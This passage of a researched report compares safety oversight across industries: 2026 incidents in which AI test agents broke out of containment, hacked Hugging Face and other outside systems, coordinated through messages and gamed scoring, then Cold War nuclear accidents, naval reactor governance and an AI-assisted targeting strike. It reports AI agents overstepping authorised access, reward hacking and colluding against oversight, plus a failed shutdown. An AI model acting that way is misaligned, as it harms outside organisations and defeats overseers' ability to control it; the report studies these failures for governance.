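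OpenAI's staff may also have become used to escapes. One employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and that staff always tried to patch them. The employee also said that OpenAI carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform, but ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

### How everyone else found out

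Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by autonomous agents and said the company did not know which model powered them. The agents had taken some internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. It had already reported the attack to the police.

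Hugging Face's staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. They used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. OpenAI had switched off safeguards of this kind for the test.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on OpenAI's network came two days later. On 20 July the two companies compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, in a post that mentioned a "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 2026). A week later it added that this model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release.

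The disclosure delay was two days counted from the alert of 19 July, compared with more than 14 months for Boeing's faulty warning light. It was about ten weeks counted from late May, when a team first saw the forbidden internet access. The public learned of the May events in August, when OpenAI staff described them at the Black Hat security conference (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose any of this. Booth explains that California and New York require large AI companies to report only critical incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, wrote that the law shouldn't give companies a choice. He said the version that the legislature passed would have covered this incident, but that the final text did not after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

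### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

OpenAI's technical report attributes the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, the models had learned not to give up, and messages from other agents drew them away from their own tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

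The word "rare" fits poorly with the rest of the report. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded this kind of conduct, so the impossible tasks brought out the tendency but did not create it. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. During a training run that helped produce the research model, probing of off-limits systems became more common.

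OpenAI also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. They published their findings the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

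OpenAI's first post said the models were after the test's solutions, but METR gave a different motive. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers and fail any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. On METR's account, hiding the answers better would have done little, but a way to report a broken task and stop might have removed the reason for the attack. OpenAI has since begun to reward models for reporting broken tasks and stopping.

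Neither investigation gives an independent account of the human decisions. OpenAI admitted that weak escalation contributed. Its technical report says the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says they "should have". METR could not settle the point, because OpenAI had limited the inquiry to how the agents behaved from 26 June to 13 July. The May events, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate the findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

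METR disclosed other limits on its work. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text except the general terms of the work, though METR said it had noted every removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, even though that model had taken part in the attack, and it could not rule out that the model had misled them. METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing. Accident investigators with a legal right of entry would not have this concern, because they do not need an invitation.

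### Pauses, and a shutdown that failed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model five days later. In August it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause as a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI also began to require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

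On 20 September a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that, under the new precautions, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, a great improvement on July. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

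OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of this kind, and describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

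OpenAI also held back a product over safety concerns, which Boeing did not do before the first MAX crash. On 28 September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

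But these pauses were short, and development continued around them. On 1 September, six weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its next model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's own rules. Such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by preparing stronger safeguards for the release. A replacement for the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

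### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other companies soon reported similar failures. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

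Four competing companies made much the same mistake at about the same time by running powerful models on hacking tasks inside barriers that turned out to be weak. Carelessness at OpenAI alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. This does not show that the profit motive was to blame, because testers working for the British government also reported an incident with Claude. Companies run far more of these tests than governments do, so the number of incidents at each is a poor measure of which is more careful.

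The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, across all major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and to let outsiders investigate the worst ones. Aviation has long had a roughly similar system, but it is mandatory for airlines and manufacturers.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic gave METR extensive access for a different purpose, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the version METR read privately. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just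 below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Brinsa reports that METR suggested Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling the factor about two rather than less than two.

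Readers cannot check the estimate. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, because publishing research methods could speed up the race that worries people, but the deletions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. They have a downside for safety too, if Fudenberg and Koh are right that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

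### Was anyone racing?

No published document shows that OpenAI let the tests continue in June, or restarted them in July, because of a rival. But there are hints that speed mattered. When OpenAI tightened its controls on 21 July, it said this came "at the cost of research velocity", which suggests that the looser controls had allowed faster research. The public evidence about OpenAI is mostly the company's own account, whereas congressional staff could read Boeing's internal emails. The Senate has opened an investigation, which could produce better evidence.

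People inside the industry believe they are racing. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI development carried out by AI. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. This is close to the remedy implied by the race models, since each company can be more cautious if its rivals are cautious too. But an agreement between rivals to hold back can raise problems under competition law, and TechSpot reports that Altman's support has already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

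A law would avoid that difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and giving the government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* more vaguely proposes joint action by the leading companies combined with government measures.

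David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (2026) in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. The charge has some merit. Large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and a waiting period that applies equally to everyone favors whoever is ahead. But the harshest parts of the plan would apply to the most advanced developers, including Anthropic, and a power to block training would give the government a check it now lacks. Boeing's influence, by contrast, left the FAA with less control over Boeing. How a company acts when a legislature drafts a specific duty is probably a better guide to its intentions than its support for regulation in general, and by that measure Bores's account of the New York law counts against OpenAI.

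### Openness on the companies' terms

These events can be read generously. OpenAI disclosed the incident two days after its own alert, though it had no legal duty to do so. It also delayed valuable work and published damaging details, including the advice to let the June run continue. Few manufacturers have let outsiders in as early as these companies did. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand transcripts and invited the researchers back twice when they pointed out gaps. Anthropic showed METR a private report that was less confident than its public one, and METR was able to tell readers so.

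The less generous reading is that both companies decided which questions the outsiders could ask or which evidence they could print, and kept building throughout. OpenAI also had little to gain from silence in July, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, and its investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. Fortune reported that security researchers and executives were putting heavy pressure on OpenAI to reveal more.

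The evidence supports the generous reading on speed and candour, but the less generous one on control. METR could inspect some of the work but could not stop any of it, so it was only a partial outside check. No independent investigator had permission to examine the June and July decisions that mattered most.

A less famous case suggests that the July disclosure depended heavily on circumstances. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. TechSpot reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but that the Australian authorities heard about the breach only in September. OpenAI may have spent part of those roughly three months finding the breach among millions of transcripts, but only OpenAI could have warned the authorities.

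## Militaries: American nuclear weapons and naval reactors

Unlike a company, an armed service can make it a crime to talk about an accident. During the Cold War, the American armed forces ran two nuclear programmes under the same secrecy laws and against the same Soviet rival. The Air Force and Navy kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use and had dozens of accidents with them, one of which nearly set off a hydrogen bomb in North Carolina. The Navy also put nuclear reactors in its submarines and larger ships, and in seventy years it has reported no reactor accident. These different records suggest that being military does not by itself determine how a developer behaves.

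### Why bombers flew with live weapons

In the mid-1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, feared that a Soviet surprise attack would destroy its aircraft on the ground. According to an official history (Strategic Air Command, 1991), SAC began keeping some loaded bombers beside the runway in October 1957, ready to leave within 15 minutes. It kept others in the air, where missiles aimed at airfields could not reach them. The same history reports that B-52s had flown more than 6,000 of these airborne alert missions by 1961. At times up to 12 armed bombers were aloft around the clock, according to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*.

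With early bombs, crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the explosives, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Newer sealed-pit weapons held the material and explosives together in one case, which made them quicker to use. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified records, shows how much opinions of the risk differed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, wrote in 1959 that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

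They reasoned that a weapon has to work every time a president orders its use and never at any other time. Each barrier against accidents is also a part that could fail in war. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, credits the journalist Eric Schlosser with stating this dilemma elegantly, and almost every dispute about the weapons involves it.

### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from the aircraft as it broke up. Each had a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

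A Mark 39 was meant to explode only after a fixed series of steps, and the crew controlled two of them. They had to pull safety pins out of the bomb's generator, using a cord that ran to the cockpit, and turn a switch from "safe" to "arm". In the first bomb, the pins were pulled out when the bomb bay twisted. The fall then started the generator, which powered the bomb. Pressure switches responded to the altitude, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a switch in it sent the signal to fire, but the arming switch was still on "safe" and stopped the signal.

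The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also wrecked the contacts the bomb needed to explode. Official accounts still conflict. A 1987 Sandia review states that the bomb's conventional explosives went off, while the Pentagon's summary states that nothing exploded. Part of the bomb, containing uranium, remains deep in the mud, and the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone digging there.

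The last switch worked, but the engineers in an internal Sandia film, which Wellerstein describes, knew of about thirty incidents in which a switch of this kind had moved unintentionally. These incidents don't give a probability, because no published figure shows how many hours such switches spent in the air, but they make the safeguard hard to call reliable. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. He concluded that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert, as The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports.

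The public heard about the crash at once but had no official account of how close the bomb had come to detonating until September 2013. That month the Guardian published Jones's memo, which Schlosser had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act (Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013)). Disclosure took more than 52 years, compared with almost seven for Boeing's ten-second test. The physicist Ralph Lapp had published an account in the 1960s that contained some errors, and Jones wrote his memo to check it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had privately told officials in January 1963 that only "the slightest margin of chance" had averted an explosion. The Pentagon's public summary mentions a parachute but not the arming sequence, and Strategic Air Command wrote in 1991 that alert operations had run "without incident" until 1966.

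Sandia's engineers had worked out most of the sequence within weeks, so the bombs' designers knew about the fault. Secrecy kept it from legislators and voters, who might have asked why the flights continued.

### The Pentagon's count, and Thule

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* lists 32 accidents, of which Goldsboro is the 21st. They include fires, crashes, lost bombs and explosions of the weapons' conventional charges. None caused even a partial nuclear detonation.

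The number of nuclear weapons accidents depends on who counts and how. The Pentagon's first list, in 1968, had 17. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) notes that the later list still omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962. The Pentagon also dropped a case in which a warhead fell eight feet from a Navy missile, reclassifying it as a "significant incident". A 1970s study cited in the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* found that at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

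Only one of the 32 accidents happened after 1968, the year SAC stopped flying armed bombers on alert. It was the explosion of a Titan II missile in Arkansas in 1980. Weapons also became safer in those years, but the timing suggests that much of the drop in accidents came from exposing them to fewer crashes.

The accident that ended the flights happened on 21 January 1968 near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. A B-52 caught fire and its crew bailed out; one of them died. The aircraft hit the sea ice, where the conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the Pentagon acknowledged the weapons the next day, while the Danish government insisted that no American aircraft could carry such weapons over Greenland. But the National Security Archive has documented that an earlier Danish prime minister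 had secretly acquiesced in nuclear deployments there. The Danish public did not get a full official study until the 1990s.

Two years before Thule, a B-52 had collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. Seven men died and plutonium contaminated the land around the village, but the alert flights continued. After Thule, the Pentagon removed nuclear weapons from the flights within a day, though Strategic Air Command maintains that the accidents alone would not have ended them. By then the flights had become expensive, and the military needed them less because land-based missiles could survive an attack without being launched first.

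### False warnings in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts falsely showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Software for testing the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had got into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces the secret complaint that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent to President Carter. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, disliked the American reply and wrote of a "complacency" about false alerts "that disturbs me".

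The warnings of June 1980 had a different cause, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty chip began replacing zeros with twos at random, and SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD saw nothing wrong because it had no display of what it was sending. Within minutes the duty officers decided the data were false, because the satellites and radars showed no launches and the numbers made no sense. The same thing happened on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault.

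The senators concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the bad data. But in 1985 the GAO, Congress's auditor, told a congressional committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It had also warned the Air Force about serious problems with the computers, but the Air Force accepted the computers anyway in September 1979, two months before the first false alarm (GAO). Both judgements can be right, because the officers had independent sensors to check and no crisis was under way, but either of those conditions could have been different.

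NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and changed their format. SAC also told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors, in most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Nobody had made these cheap, obvious repairs in advance. Until that June, NORAD had kept no records of false messages from its equipment, though its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year.

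### Locks, switches and the burned board

Civilian laboratories designed the weapons and the armed services operated them, so the United States had something like an outside check on its arsenal. The laboratories could inspect and object, but usually only the Pentagon could order a change. The National Security Archive (2022) published a declassified history by William Stevens, a former Sandia official, that covers several of these disputes. Stevens was on one side of them, and some passages seem to favor it.

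Permissive Action Links are coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until the crew enters a code. The United States fitted them first to weapons in allied countries, where it feared seizure or unauthorised use. Commanders worried that a lost or delayed code would leave them unable to use their weapons in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

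Sandia also proposed devices that would close a weapon's circuits only if they sensed the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration. Its staff called them "goofproofers", and Air Force officers answered that they had no "goof off" personnel. But the officers had a point about readiness. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, had made it more carefully in 1959, when he wrote of a "point of balance" between safety and quick reaction.

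By the mid-1970s Sandia could no longer predict how some weapons would behave in a fire or a crash. In 1974 its vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed modification or retirement. The laboratory's staff toured offices with a board of burned and crushed components. Senior defence officials reacted angrily, and Stevens describes the response as "mostly delaying actions". Some officials reasoned that because no weapon had yet exploded by accident, they could keep studying the matter and wait for better designs. This is a poor argument because the rate of such accidents needs to be below one in many years, and a few decades without one are compatible with a rate that is far too high.

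The Pentagon accepted many of the recommendations in principle in 1979, but B-52s stood on alert with the SRAM, a nuclear missile of doubtful safety, until 1990. Sixteen years of internal memos had failed to get the missile taken off alert. Then laboratory directors testified to Congress and the Washington Post exposed the problem. Within months, the publicity led Defense Secretary Dick Cheney to ban the missile from alert aircraft in peacetime.

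The check sometimes worked without newspaper coverage. When a review found that a crew member could tamper with the Polaris submarine missile and launch it without authority, a civilian official rejected the Navy's proposed fix as too weak. A senior Pentagon official agreed, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on a better fix.

### Must complex systems fail?

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for accidents like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, leaving little chance to intervene. He argued that in systems with both properties, small faults will occasionally combine into a disaster that no operator could have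 understood in time. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts and connections. He thought that nuclear weapons and nuclear power should be abandoned.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to escape this fate: air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short moving runway, often at night. According to what others came to call high-reliability theory, such organisations succeed because leaders put safety first, people and equipment have backup, staff train constantly, and the culture lets anyone raise an alarm, so that even a junior sailor can stop a landing on a carrier.

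Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The absence of an accidental nuclear war fits both, since Perrow never claimed that disasters would be frequent. Sagan therefore examined the details behind that record, where the theories' predictions differ. High-reliability theory predicts that backups make the system safer and that commanders learn from near misses, while Perrow's theory predicts that backups sometimes create new dangers and that learning is patchy.

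Sagan chose the American nuclear arsenal partly because its apparent success made it a hard test for the pessimists. He found more support for them than for the optimists. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence and raised the alarm. The figure was a bear. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing. A few days later, a radar station reported a missile from Cuba because operators were running a test tape just as a satellite came into view. Test data misled NORAD again in 1979.

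Thule was Sagan's best example of a backup that made things worse. The bomber was there to watch an early-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent its crew could tell headquarters whether the Soviet Union had attacked. But the bomber carried hydrogen bombs, and if it had crashed onto the base or one of the bombs had exploded, SAC would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft together. The same thing would happen in an attack, so SAC could have mistaken the accident for one.

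Sagan also thought that organisations learn badly from such events because officers protect their careers and their services. They blame a 46-cent chip or a careless technician and leave the design unchanged. Military discipline, which the optimists counted as an advantage, can turn into a loyalty that leads people to hide mistakes.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had set up a straw man. He said the Berkeley group had described how a few unusual organisations stayed reliable, and had never promised that any organisation could prevent every accident. He also thought the two approaches complemented each other. Perrow welcomed Sagan's book, especially its attention to power and interests, which he thought his own theory had underplayed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues criticised both sides in 2009. They argued that carriers and air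 traffic control have more slack than Perrow's worst cases, so success there is weak evidence about those cases. They also noted that reliability is different from safety, because every part can work as specified while the whole does something dangerous. This fits the Goldsboro bomb, in which one component after another worked as its designers intended.

Either side of the debate can cite almost any near miss as evidence, so it is more useful to compare the remedies they propose. Perrow's theory implies that a developer should simplify a system, slow it down or give it up, and SAC got its best result by giving up the flights. The optimists advise changing the organisation, and the Navy's submarines are the strongest evidence that this can work.

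### The Thresher and SUBSAFE

The submarine Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep-dive test off Cape Cod, killing all 129 men aboard. A Navy court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room. Spray would then have shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines.

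Before the dive, the shipyard tested 145 of the submarine's brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14% below standard. The submarine had some 3,000 such joints, so around 400 were defective if the sample was typical, but the yard did not test the rest. Some analysts of the underwater sound recordings dispute that a pipe burst and think an electrical failure came first. The Navy kept most of the inquiry's records secret until a retired submarine captain sued, and it began releasing them in 2020, 57 years after the sinking.

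Within two months of the loss, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification programme deliberately limited to the parts that keep the sea out and the parts that bring a submarine back to the surface if water gets in. The Navy requires recorded proof, such as a measurement or a test result, that each of these parts matches its design, and an engineer's opinion is not enough. It does not let a submarine dive without a valid certificate. A manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group audits both.

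The Navy often cites 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of SUBSAFE, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats. After the end of the Second World War, the Navy lost three submarines outside combat in the 18 years before SUBSAFE and one in the more than 60 years since. That one was the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and two nuclear torpedoes aboard. It had no SUBSAFE certificate, because the Navy had postponed the full work to return it to sea sooner. Nobody has established why it sank, so completing the work might not have saved it.

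Test records are reliable only if the people who keep them are honest. For more than thirty years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified the results of strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. The fraud was discovered in 2017, and she pleaded guilty in 2021.

### One office for every reactor

An office called Naval Reactors controls the Navy's reactors from design to disposal and sets the standards for the people who operate them. Hyman Rickover, an engineer and later an admiral, built the office in the late 1940s and ran it for more than thirty years. Its director interviews every officer who applies. Its representatives in the shipyards and laboratories report to headquarters rather than to local managers. Examiners test each ship's crew regularly, and a crew that fails can lose permission to run its reactor.

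By the early 2020s the Navy had accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation and had reported no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed anyone. The Navy is a closed operator, so outsiders cannot check all of this. But a serious accident would be hard to hide on a ship that visits foreign ports, and much smaller lapses have become public. In 2008, for example, the Navy disclosed that the submarine Houston had been leaking tiny amounts of radioactive water for up to two years.

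Other military reactors did much worse. In 1961 an experimental reactor in the US Army's small programme exploded in Idaho, killing three operators. The Soviet navy had several serious reactor accidents, including one during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people. The good record is therefore due to this organisation and its methods rather than to military control.

| | Nuclear weapons in the Cold War | Naval reactors | AI companies in 2026 |
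|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides technical questions | The armed services, with advice from the laboratories | Naval Reactors | Company executives |
| Tenure | Commanders usually moved on after a few years | The director serves eight years | Executives or the board can replace safety staff at any time |
| Reporting line | Split between the services and a civilian agency | The director answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, with access to both cabinet secretaries | To the chief executive and the board |
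| Designs | Dozens of weapon types | A few small reactor types, in use for decades | New models every few months |

When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan issued an executive order that set the office's powers and gave its director an eight-year term. Congress later put both into law. Most defence secretaries and chiefs of the Navy serve for less time than that, so a director can refuse a request and outlast the person who made it.

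The physics and the incentives helped too. A submarine reactor is far smaller than one in a power station, so it has less heat to remove after a shutdown. Rickover also preferred simple, sturdy designs, which removed some of the complexity, in Perrow's terms. Safety and readiness conflict less in a reactor than in a bomb, because a captain needs a safe reactor in order to fight, and the crew sleeps a few metres from it. But they can still conflict. If the court of inquiry was right, an automatic shutdown that protected the Thresher's reactor also took away the power that might have driven the submarine to the surface. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could recover power faster.

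Naval Reactors is a weak model in one respect: it regulates the reactors it develops, so it is not a fully independent check. Civilian regulators have reviewed its designs but do not license its ships. An office with so much authority depends on the person who holds it. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting tens of thousands of dollars in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines.

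### What AI developers could copy

Three of the four features in the table are organisational, so a company or a legislature could adopt them. An AI company could let product managers choose only among training and testing plans that a separate technical authority had approved. A SUBSAFE-style rule would have required proof that the containment worked before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026, and someone other than the people who wanted the results would have judged that proof. The evaluators Dario Amodei wants to station inside companies would resemble Naval Reactors' representatives in the shipyards, if they reported to someone outside the company.

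Tenure is harder for an AI company to copy. Congress set the term for Rickover's successors, but a company board that promises a safety chief eight years can usually break the promise. Rickover's successors also have a customer that cannot go elsewhere, whereas an AI company that waits for its safety chief's signature may lose sales to competitors unless the same rule binds them.

Standard designs are the feature of naval reactors that AI lacks most. Naval engineers can calculate how a reactor will respond to a fault, then learn from decades of running the same type. AI companies train a new model every few months and discover much of its behaviour afterwards. Their position is closer to that of Sandia in the 1970s, which could not work out how unsafe its weapons were in a fire. AI companies would have little recorded proof to support a SUBSAFE certificate for a model's intentions.

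But SUBSAFE certified only certain parts of a submarine. A similar programme for AI would certify the barriers that contain a model and the controls that stop it. These change more slowly than the models, and engineers can test them by trying to break them. Such a programme would have started by testing parts like OpenAI's automatic shutdown, which failed in September 2026.

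## Militaries: AI-assisted targeting and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Unlike the nuclear weapons in the Cold War accidents, which nobody had meant to use, this missile was fired intentionally. American forces were using an AI-enabled system called Maven to help choose targets, and they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

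### From sensor data to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's main product is now the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir builds from its own software and other firms' AI models. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes step by step how the system works.

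Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models scan the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a military object, and analysts check the labels. When an operator selects an object as a target, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Language models (Anthropic's Claude at the start of the war) summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

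A person therefore decides whether a label is right, whether the object is a lawful target and whether to attack it, but the software has already largely determined what that person sees and in what order.

Fixed sites such as military bases usually go through a slower targeting process. CENTCOM has compiled a list of them over decades, which military lawyers examine. Reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Former military leaders told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the compound in Minab was probably on this list. If so, the computer-vision models did not discover it.

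### What is established and what officials allege

The missile was almost certainly American. Just Security notes that fragments matched the Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that in May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. A local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, and Iranian state media reported 182. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

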